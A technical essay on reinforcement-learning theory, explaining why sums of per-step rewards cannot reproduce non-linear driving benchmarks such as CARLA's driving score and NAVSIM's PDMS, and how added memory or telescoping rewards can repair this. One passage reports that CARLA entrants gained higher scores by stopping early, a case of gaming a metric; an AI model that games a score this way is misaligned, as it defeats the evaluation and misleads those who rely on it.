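# Why additive per-step rewards cannot express non-linear performance metrics, and how learned rewards try to close the gap

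## Rewards, returns and the scores by which driving is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that lead to a large total. This suits tasks whose value builds up piece by piece, such as an arcade game with points. Most driving benchmarks instead score a whole drive, or a batch of drives, and they tend to multiply safety by progress or by time, so a crash lowers the credit for everything else the car did well. Training a car for such a score requires rewards whose sum can stand in for a score that is not a sum.

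Whether such rewards exist is a mathematical question, separate from whether a car could learn from them in a reasonable time and from whether the grade measures good driving.

### One drive, step by step

A car in a simulator has to follow a 1,000-metre route through a town. The program driving it is the agent. Ten times a second, the agent receives the state, which describes the car's speed and position, the lane, the traffic light ahead and the cars nearby. It responds with an action, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and training changes this rule. An episode is one drive, from the start line until the car arrives or the simulator ends the run, and a trajectory is the record of the states and actions in an episode.

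The per-step reward is the single number the agent receives after each action. Suppose the designer gives 1 for every metre of progress and deducts 100 for each collision or red-light violation. This is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on what happened earlier in the drive. If the car bumps another vehicle at 300 metres, runs a red light at 600 and gets permanently stuck at 800, the sum of its rewards, called the return, is 800 − 200 = 600.

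Most algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them up, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.24%. None of the driving metrics below discounts anything, so discounting can make the return differ from the metric even when the metric involves no multiplication. Training usually aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

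Many methods also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of a state, which is the expected return from that point on under the current policy. The critic relies on the Bellman equation, under which a state's value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, use the critic as a baseline. If the critic predicts a return of 300 from a junction, and braking for the amber light leads to a return of 350, braking has an estimated advantage of +50, and the update makes braking more probable in that state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several such updates from one batch of experience. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive to push an action's probability more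 than, say, 20% above or below what it was when the agent collected the batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping −0.39. Some recent driving work drops the critic. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of plans for the same scene. Each plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

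### The DAI 2020 metric and the CARLA driving score

The 2020 conference on distributed artificial intelligence, DAI 2020, held a driving competition in a simulator called SMARTS. The call for entries, DAI 2020's *DAI2020 SMARTS Competition of Autonomous Driving* (2020), promised repeated runs with different random seeds on every route and named the quantities that would count. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who later trained a driver on this metric, give the formula:

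score = α · A · (1 − B/Bmax) + β · (1 − C/W) + γ · D/L

A is the share of routes that the car completes without a critical infraction such as a crash. B is the average time it takes and Bmax the maximum time. C is the car's average distance from the centre of its lane, W half the width of the road, D the average distance driven along the route and L the route's length. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1, and Qian and colleagues set them to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for their loop-shaped course. (This γ is not the discount factor.) A policy that completes 90% of its routes without a critical infraction in half the maximum time, strays on average a fifth of the way to the road's edge and covers 95% of the distance scores 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.475 = 0.735. Only the first term is non-linear. Raising A by ten percentage points would add 0.02 to this policy's score, but 0.036 to the score of a policy that needed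 only a tenth of the maximum time.

CARLA is another simulator, and its public leaderboard sends agents along fixed routes through traffic. For each route, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score as

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + sum of c × n)

R is route completion, the percentage of the route that the car covered. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Each type of infraction has a coefficient c, and n is the number of times it happened. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Some scenarios can block the car indefinitely, so the simulator releases it after four minutes and applies a coefficient of 0.40. Driving slower than nearby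 traffic has a coefficient of up to 0.40, assessed at every quarter of the route. Distance driven off the road does not count towards R. The simulator ends the run if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route or takes no action for 180 seconds.

The 800-metre drive above has R = 80, one collision with a vehicle and one red light. So P = 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476, and the driving score is 38.1.

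Without the red light, the score would have been 80 / 1.7 = 47.1, so running it lowered the score by 9 points. Had the car not hit anything beforehand, the same red light would have lowered the score by nearly 23 points, from 80 to 57.1. Similarly, each ten metres of progress add a full point on a clean drive but less than half a point on this one. The designer's reward always subtracts 100 for the red light and adds 1 for the metre. The score's dependence on past infractions also creates a problem for a critic. Under a plain sum, the rewards already collected are the same however the drive continues, so the critic can leave them out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that a non-linear function does not distribute over past and future returns, which invalidates the Bellman equation. A critic given the road ahead but not the past infractions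 could not determine how much the next metre would add to the CARLA score.

Older results use a different penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiply the score by a fixed factor at each infraction, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, which would give this drive 33.6. Version 2.0 kept the multiplicative form until March 2025, when CARLA replaced it because entrants had found they could score higher by stopping early. Driving scores from before and after that change therefore do not belong in the same ranking.

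### PDMS and EPDMS

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic. The agent sees the camera images and other sensor data for one moment and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then carries out the plan while everyone else on the road moves as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, named after a rule-based planner that used the same scoring function:

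PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

EPDMS, the extended version, comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · LK + 2 · HC + 2 · EC) / 16

The table explains the abbreviations. Its wording for the newer subscores follows *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) and the NAVSIM benchmark's notes, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*.

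| Subscore | What it checks | Values | In PDMS | In EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | no at-fault collision (½ for hitting a static object) | 0, ½, 1 | multiplier | multiplier |
| DAC | the car stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 | multiplier | multiplier |
| DDC | no driving against the traffic | 0, ½, 1 | absent | multiplier |
| TLC | obedience to traffic lights | 0, 1 | absent | multiplier |
| EP | progress, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve | 0 to 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
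| TTC | time to collision stays above a threshold | 0, 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| C, HC | acceleration and jerk within limits; HC also takes in the car's motion just before the plan | 0, 1 | weight 2 | weight 2 |
| LK | no long stretch far from the lane's centre, junctions excepted | 0, 1 | absent | weight 2 |
| EC | successive plans agree in their dynamics | 0, 1 | absent | weight 2 |

Suppose the car has to get round a parked van. The reference planner could safely cover 20 metres in the four seconds and the car's plan covers 15, so EP = 0.75. The plan is smooth, but it pulls out too close to a cyclist and fails the time-to-collision check, so its PDMS is (3.75 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.48. If it left a wide enough gap to pass the check, its PDMS would be 0.90. Clipping a traffic cone would halve either score, and putting a wheel outside the drivable area would reduce it to zero. A car that holds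 its speed and heading averages 22% on *NAVSIM*'s selection of difficult scenes, and the human drivers average 95%. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from earlier planning work. They seem to matter less than the multipliers, since the top three places in the 2024 competition stayed the same under equal weights.

If the plan with the wider gap uses the oncoming lane to pass the van, its PDMS stays at 0.90, because PDMS has no term for this. In EPDMS, a DDC of zero would reduce the whole score to zero, even though there may be no other way past. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that sets the agent's subscore to 1 where the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. If the filter applies and the plan passes LK, HC and EC, it scores 14.75 / 16 = 0.92. An early release of the scoring code handled the filter differently, so published EPDMS figures should be compared with care. *DriveFuture*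 (2026) marks the older scores with an asterisk.

A two-stage version multiplies the EPDMS of the first plan by a weighted average of the agent's scores in artificially rendered follow-up scenes, with most weight on scenes that begin close to where the first plan ended. For example, a first plan scoring 0.8 and follow-ups averaging 0.7 give 0.56. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found that the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores from full interactive simulation, against 70% for the single-stage score, though they had to leave TLC, LK and EC out of the comparison. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) specifies that EPDMS means the single-stage score on the widely used test set navtest.

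### Averaging before or after combining

A benchmark runs many episodes and averages at some stage to produce one number. Here x denotes the quantities measured in one episode, such as completion, infractions and time, and f is the aggregation function that combines them.

A trajectory-level metric is the average of f(x) over episodes. A policy-level metric is f applied to the average of x.

CARLA's driving score is trajectory-level. Each route gets its own product R × P, and the leaderboard reports the mean. A policy that finishes one route with a penalty of 0.5 and covers only 20% of another without infractions scores 50 and 20, for a mean of 35. Multiplying the average completion of 60 by the average penalty of 0.75 would give 45, and CARLA warns that its global driving score is not that product. PDMS is also trajectory-level, with the four-second plan as the episode, and *S2Planner* (2026)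 likewise warns against recomputing it from averaged subscores.

The size of the error can be calculated from the figures Lian and colleagues publish for human drivers. Across navtest, the humans have perfect averages on NC and DAC, which makes the formula linear, so the averaged subscores reproduce the reported PDMS of 94.7. In a subset that Lian and colleagues selected because the human's EPDMS was below 80, putting the averaged subscores through the EPDMS formula gives 54.8, while the reported score is 50.0. The calculated score is higher because of how the scenes were selected. A scene with no failed multiplier could be selected only if its weighted average was poor, so good multipliers and good weighted averages rarely occur together.

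The DAI metric is policy-level because it multiplies A, a success rate defined only over a set of drives, by a term that contains a mean time. Qian and colleagues write the general form as ρ(E[ν(η)]), where ν evaluates each trajectory η, possibly on several dimensions, E takes the expectation over trajectories, and ρ aggregates the results. The lane and distance terms are linear, so averaging before or after aggregating gives the same result, but for the product the order can reverse the ranking of two policies.

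Consider only A · (1 − B/Bmax), and two invented policies. The careful one always arrives safely and always uses 80% of the permitted time. It gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 by either method. The erratic one does exactly the same on half its drives and on the other half crashes after 20% of the time. If the crashed runs count towards the mean time, its success rate is 0.5 and its mean time is 50%, so the policy-level score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the erratic driver wins. Scored drive by drive, it gets 0.2 for each safe run and 0 for each crash, an average of 0.1, and loses. The crashes help it in the first calculation because they are quick. (In the full DAI formula the distance term, with its weight of 0.5, would more than cancel this advantage.)

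The same formula can therefore be either kind of metric. The two readings of a product differ by the covariance of its factors, here −0.15, and the gap shrinks as the evaluator averages each factor over more drives before multiplying. With n independent drives per batch, the erratic policy's expected score is 0.25 − 0.15/n, so a batch of one gives the trajectory-level score of 0.1. The careful policy still leads at two drives per batch, ties with the erratic one at three, and falls behind from four onwards. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that a policy optimal for a non-linear function of true averages need not be optimal for the finite batches used to test it. The number of drives per batch is therefore part of the metric's definition.

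Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent receives several rewards at once, calls the trajectory-level form expected scalarised returns (ESR) and the policy-level form scalarised expected returns (SER). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's average returns are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, yet it scores zero in every episode. Which form is right depends on who bears the outcome. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a patient, who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that result, with a company that processes thousands of videos and cares about average cost and delay. A passenger is in the patient's position, while a fleet operator is closer to the company's, at least for delay.

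Mertens and colleagues add a third place to apply the non-linearity, within each step. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps do not amount to one heavy crash, so it makes sense to apply the non-linear function to each impact separately and add up the results. An ordinary per-step reward can do that, but problems arise when the function applies to totals. If the aggregation function is a weighted sum, all three placements favour the same policy, and the designer can give the weighted sum as the reward at each step.

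NAVSIM is a special case because the agent makes only one plan per scene. A trainer can use that plan's PDMS as the only reward, so the return equals the metric. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that driving scores are increasingly used as rewards. A long CARLA route also ends with a score, but only after thousands of decisions, and the agent has to work out which of them contributed to it. Under a policy-level metric, a single drive can't be scored until the other drives are finished.

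## Proofs of what a sum of rewards cannot express

Training a car on rewards assumes that some reward function can represent the goal. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in its most general form, known as the reward hypothesis, in 2004. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues quote it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this were always true, every driving metric would have a suitable reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it is true. The DAI product of success and time violates one of them, and CARLA's driving score violates another.

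### One number or several

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. On this view, even a squirrel whose only goal is to survive must learn to perceive, remember and generalise to do so. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes the reasoning that even a simple goal may require a wide variety of skills in a complex environment.

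Silver and his co-authors knew that most agents have several goals at once. In passages quoted by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they argue that one signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. They add that a method built for a special case, such as multi-objective learning, does not usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. Sutton narrowed the claim in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), saying that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent still needs a model of the world, for example. The defence is therefore that a suitable signal exists, and an agent's failure to learn from a particular reward would not refute it.

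Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation, but they object that most real decisions involve trade-offs between several objectives, and that a sum with fixed weights cannot express some of those trade-offs. Suppose a cautious policy scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed on every drive, a hasty policy scores 0 and 1, and a balanced policy scores 0.4 on both. With any weights that sum to 1, the balanced policy gets 0.4 and the better of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no weighting makes the balanced policy the best. Multiplying safety by speed on each drive does, because the balanced policy then scores 0.16 and the other two score 0.

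Vamplew and colleagues also reverse the argument from generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general. An agent that has kept separate records of comfort, speed and safety can also adapt almost at once if a fleet operator decides that comfort should count for more, whereas an agent that has seen only the total cannot. They further argue from biology that hunger, thirst and pain work on such different time scales that no animal could merge them into one signal.

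The biological argument seems the weakest of these. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the drives, and if their weights depend on context, the context can be included in the state. The paper attributes the difficulty to the form of a goal, particularly when the goal sets conditions on averages. For driving metrics, this means that a weighted sum of a hundred quantities is no harder to express as a sum of rewards than a single quantity, but a product of two averages may be impossible to express.

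### The conditions a goal has to meet

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. One policy is better than another if, from some history length onwards, its distribution over histories is always preferred to the other's. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. A version of the proof exists in the proof-checking language Lean.

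The first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of expected utility dates from the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they tie.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a lottery between X and Z is better than a lottery with the same odds between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

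Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Given the other four, it means that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ, which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers tend to dispute, since it requires a verdict on every pair of options, including pairs such as justice and mercy that some consider incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a designer who writes down a reward function gives up the possibility of incomparable values. Bowling and colleagues use the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and ask whether one number can capture the trade-offs. A driving benchmark's published formula ranks every pair of policies, whether or not the formula is a good one, so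 completeness and transitivity hold automatically. Driving metrics have trouble satisfying independence and the fifth axiom.

### A coin flip that beats both policies

The non-linear part of the DAI metric is A × (1 − b), where A is the share of drives that succeed and b is the mean time as a share of the maximum. A fast, risky policy that succeeds on half its drives and uses 20% of the maximum time on average scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A slow, safe policy that always succeeds but uses 60% of the maximum time on average gets the same score, 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40.

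Now let the car flip a coin before each drive to decide which of the two policies to follow. This mixture policy succeeds on 75% of its drives and uses 40% of the time on average. It scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is more than either of the policies it consists of. (An uneven coin does worse. If the car picks the fast policy with probability p, the score is 0.40 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which peaks at p = 0.5.)

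No sum of rewards can agree with this ranking. Under any reward rule, the fast policy has some expected return F and the slow policy some expected return S. Half of the mixture's drives come from each policy, so its expected return is (F + S)/2, which is never above the larger of F and S. This holds even if the reward is computed from a complete recording of the drive, so neither adding memory to the state nor discounting helps.

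The product violates the independence axiom. The two policies have the same score, so under the axiom, replacing one with the other in half of a fleet's drives should make no difference, but it raises the score by 0.05. The whole gain comes from averaging over drives before multiplying. If every drive takes exactly its policy's mean time and the evaluator scores each drive separately, the fast policy, the slow policy and the mixture all score 0.40.

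A car's neural network does not need a coin, or a memory of how the coin landed, to match the mixture's success rate and mean time. A policy that randomises afresh in each state can visit every state, and use every action there, as often on average as the mixture does. Whether a fleet that fails on a quarter of its trips is desirable concerns the choice of metric rather than the use of rewards.

A limit on an average can also create a preference that a sum of rewards cannot express. Suppose a city allows at most one drive in a hundred to end in a crash and otherwise wants speed. A policy with a 1% crash rate and an average speed of 30 km/h is then better than one with a 2% crash rate and an average speed of 50 km/h, which breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with a third that never crashes and averages 20 km/h gives crash rates of 0.5% and 1%, both permitted, and average speeds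 of 25 and 35 km/h. The mixture containing the faster policy is now better, so the preference has reversed. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement-learning theorist, raised constrained problems as a challenge to the reward hypothesis in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to trace the conflict to independence and continuity.

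CARLA's driving score satisfies the first four axioms, including independence, because it is an average of scores for single routes, so a mixture always gets the average of its parts. It violates the fifth. Suppose a car at the start of its route can either cover 50% of the route without any infraction or cover 80% and hit one vehicle. The clean drive scores 50 and the longer one 80 / 1.7 = 47.1, so the clean drive is better. If the car has already hit a vehicle at the start line, the same two continuations score 50 / 1.7 = 29.4 and 80 / 2.4 = 33.3, so the longer one is better. The earlier collision reverses the preference between the two continuations, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. A reward equal to the change in the score at each step would express the metric, but it depends on past infractions, so the state must record them.

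### Two filling stations

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed the limits of Markov rewards with very small examples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, before Bowling and colleagues found their axioms. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who only receives rewards. Alice can define the task in three ways. She may name a set of acceptable policies, all of which should have a higher expected return than every other policy. She may rank policies, though not necessarily every pair. Or she may rank trajectories of a fixed length, for instance putting those in which Bob reaches the goal safely in under thirty steps first, and those in which he only gets to a halfway point in under twenty steps second.

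For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward captures. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. This is like a car that passes two filling stations and should refuel at exactly one of them, where the state includes which station the car is at but not how full its tank is.

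Let the reward for stopping be r₁ at the first station and r₂ at the second, and let the rewards for driving past be s₁ and s₂. Stopping only at the first station has to beat stopping at both, so r₁ + s₂ > r₁ + r₂, and therefore s₂ > r₂. Stopping only at the second has to beat not stopping at all, so s₁ + r₂ > s₁ + s₂, and therefore r₂ > s₂, which contradicts the first result. The value of stopping at the second station depends on what the car did at the first, but the reward cannot take that into account. Abel and colleagues found that a reward still cannot express their example after changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state. For a similar reason, a reward cannot express the instruction "always move in the same direction" when the state contains only the agent's position.

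Another of their examples is less convincing. The task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can separate two policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start because the two policies produce identical histories, which leaves no clear basis for preferring one. They count cases like the filling-station example as real failures and attribute them to the fifth axiom.

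Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a reward exists. It rests on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with one reward for each pair of state and action. The weight is the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The procedure for a set of acceptable policies goes as follows:

1. Compute these visit counts for every acceptable policy, and for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
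2. Write down that all acceptable policies have equal returns, and that each of the neighbouring policies has a return lower by at least a margin ε. These are linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for such systems, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

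Checking the neighbours is enough because a sequence of one-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one, and a sequence that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour before entering it. In the filling-station example, the neighbours are stopping twice and never stopping, and the two inequalities above rule out a positive ε.

The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as long as the rewards can take any value. If they must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for ranked policies is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems. The test also needs a complete list of states and the exact probabilities of moving between them, which a designer has for a small grid but not for a town full of traffic. A task can also be expressible in each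 of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both.

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues studied environments with a handful of states and actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments don't represent what people want from cars, so the exact shares matter little here. Another experiment used a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. An agent trained on a reward from the test quickly learned one of the two very cautious policies that the task allowed. Agents trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire fell slightly short of matching an allowed policy perfectly on average, because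 that reward favours somewhat different behaviour.

### Why only weighted sums survive

The filling stations example shows that a sum of rewards cannot express some orderings of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, determine exactly which ones it cannot express for tasks that combine several objectives. Each objective i has its own Markov reward Rᵢ and expected discounted return Jᵢ, and the metric can be any rule that turns J₁, …, Jₖ into a ranking of all policies. They prove (Theorem 1) that if some single Markov reward yields the same ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ yields it too. The converse is easy because the designer can give the weighted sum as the reward at each step, a case that *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists as a standard example.

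The proof uses the same visit counts as the linear-programming test. A policy's counts form a vector m, with one entry for each state-action pair, and a reward function is a vector R of the same length. The expected return is then R · m, which is linear in m. Suppose R ranks policies the same way the metric does. Two policies with the same values of J₁, …, Jₖ tie under the metric, so they must also tie under R. Therefore, any change in visit counts that leaves every Jᵢ unchanged must also leave R · m unchanged.

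So far the argument covers only changes that lead from one actual policy to another. Skalse and Abate extend it with a lemma showing that the vectors policies can produce have room around them in every direction within the flat space they occupy. A small enough change in any direction in that space therefore leads from one actual policy to another, and because everything is linear, what holds for small changes holds for large ones. The proof then follows from linear algebra, because a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions, plus a constant.

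The geometry also explains why the coin flip has a higher product than either policy. On a graph of A against 1 − b, policies with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, while policies with equal products lie on a curve. The curve through the fast and slow policies bends below the straight line between them. The coin flip is the midpoint of that line, so it lies above the curve.

Taking logarithms does not turn A × (1 − b) into a sum of per-step rewards. Although log(A × (1 − b)) equals log A + log(1 − b), these are logarithms of averages over many drives. A per-step reward can only contribute to an average, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Squaring a weighted sum of averages, or taking its logarithm, is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but every other non-linear rule fails. Skalse and Abate consider several, including judging a policy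 by its worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and putting safety strictly first with speed as a tie-breaker. None has a Markov reward except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective is always the worst.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about how a society should rank uncertain prospects when both the society and its members maximise expected utility. He showed that if the society is indifferent between prospects whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem replaces the members with objectives. It needs its own proof because the number of possible trajectories may be infinite, and because the indifference assumption covers only prospects that some policy can produce.

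The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 that is the same for every objective, but the DAI metric counts whole drives without discounting. The mixture argument doesn't need this assumption, so the conclusion for the DAI product still holds. The theorem also covers only rankings that depend on the average of each objective, which excludes CARLA's driving score.

Skalse and Abate's result on risk is more relevant to metrics that score each trajectory. Someone averse to risk may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total before averaging. By Theorem 2, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A second reward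 therefore cannot have a return equal to the logarithm of the first reward's return, and the changes the theorem does allow have no effect on attitudes to risk.

The reason is again that the right choice depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If its objective penalizes variation in the total heavily enough, it should choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first number.

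Theorem 2 requires agreement on every conceivable trajectory, including those the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a designer can apply any transformation to the return. But the designer then needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would induce different behaviour in other environments. Silver and his co-authors' statement that one signal can represent risk-averse preferences is therefore correct if the signal may depend on the whole history, but generally false if it depends only on the current step.

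### Matching the best policy and matching the ordering

Theorems 1 and 2 are about complete rankings of policies. Making a single chosen policy optimal is much easier. Skalse and Abate note that any stationary deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal under a reward of 0 for the action it would take and −1 for any other. In the filling station example, rewarding a stop at the first station and penalizing a stop at the second makes it optimal to stop only at the first. The contradiction arose only because Alice wanted both solutions to count as equally good and better than the rest.

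Policies that randomise are an exception. A Markov reward can make the coin-flip mixture optimal only if it makes the fast and slow policies optimal too, so an agent that has learned either one earns no more reward by switching to the mixture. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

The 0-or-−1 reward is of little practical use, since anyone who can write it down already knows the ideal policy. It also ranks imperfect policies badly. A car that drives ideally except for braking slightly too early at twenty moments gets −20, while a car whose only mistake is swerving into a lorry, which ends the drive, gets −1. CARLA's driving score would rank the first car higher.

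Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of policies because training in a complex environment usually doesn't reach the optimum, so the reward has to compare the policies that the algorithm might generate. Abel and colleagues make the same point with their grid, where specifying only the optimum leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Throughout training, these comparisons determine which actions each policy-gradient update makes more probable, and an engineer who keeps the version with the highest return relies on the reward to rank all the versions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, go further and treat rewards as mere notation. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they order policies the same way.

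Still, a designer does not need a reward that reproduces the whole ordering of policies. One misordered pair makes a metric inexpressible, even if both policies are so bad that training never comes near them, and the theorems do not measure how serious the error is. A designer may not need a fixed reward either. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no stationary reward can express goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state, but that re-weighting the reward during training can overcome this limit.

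The violation can be small, as this example with the full DAI metric shows. The metric puts a weight of 0.4 on the product and 0.5 on distance, and the lane term can be left out if two policies keep to their lanes equally well. Suppose one policy always succeeds, uses 60% of the time and covers the whole route, while the other succeeds on 90% of its drives, uses 48.6% of the time and covers 95% of the distance. Both score 0.660, and the coin-flip mixture of the two scores 0.661. This difference proves that no sum of rewards reproduces the metric, but a weighted sum that scored both policies and the mixture equally would be wrong by only about 0.001. Skalse and Abate leave open the problem of bounding how much performance a designer can lose by training on the nearest Markov reward instead of the metric.

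## Proofs of when memory or re-weighting repairs the mismatch

The impossibility proofs assume that the state definition is fixed and that the reward never changes during training. Skalse and Abate, for instance, require the substitute reward to use the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the original problem. If the designer can add information to the state, a reward can express any metric that scores each drive separately, including CARLA's. A metric that multiplies averages over many drives, such as the DAI product, requires a reward that changes with the policy.

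### Paying the change in the score

Suppose a car hits another vehicle after 40% of a CARLA route. The collision has a coefficient of 0.70, so the score falls from 40 to 40 / 1.7 = 23.5, a loss of 16.5 points. At 80% of the route, the same collision would lower the score by 32.9 points. After either collision, each further percentage point of the route adds 1 / 1.7 = 0.59 points instead of 1. A reward that does not depend on past events cannot reflect this reduction.

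The remedy is to add two running totals to the state: the route completion R and the sum S of the coefficients of all infractions so far. The score at step t is then Φₜ = Rₜ / (1 + Sₜ), and the reward is the change in that score:

rₜ = Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ

With the totals in the state, this is a Markov reward. When the agent adds up its rewards over a whole drive, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the final score remains. (The score at the start is zero.) Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For the 800-metre drive that opened the discussion of CARLA, the payments are as follows:

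| Part of the drive | Payment | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| first 300 metres | +30.00 | 30.00 |
| collision with a vehicle | −12.35 | 17.65 |
| next 300 metres | +17.65 | 35.29 |
| red light | −6.72 | 28.57 |
| last 200 metres | +9.52 | 38.10 |

The time of a collision affects the individual rewards, but not their total if the car finishes the route. A car that collides at 40% and one that collides at 80% both end with 58.8, because the car that collides earlier has a smaller deduction but receives rewards at the lower rate for longer.

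Some of CARLA's other rules need a little more memory. The minimum-speed rule needs a record of speeds since the last quarter of the route, and the rules for blocked and inactive cars need timers.

### How much memory a metric needs

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the same construction for any function f of the rewards in an episode. The new reward at each step is f of all the original rewards up to and including that step, minus f of the rewards before it. The new state consists of the original state and a memory h, which a fixed rule updates after every step. If f is a product, h starts at 1 and is multiplied by each original reward, and the new reward is the change in h. If f is a minimum, h is the smallest original reward so far, and the new reward is negative whenever h falls.

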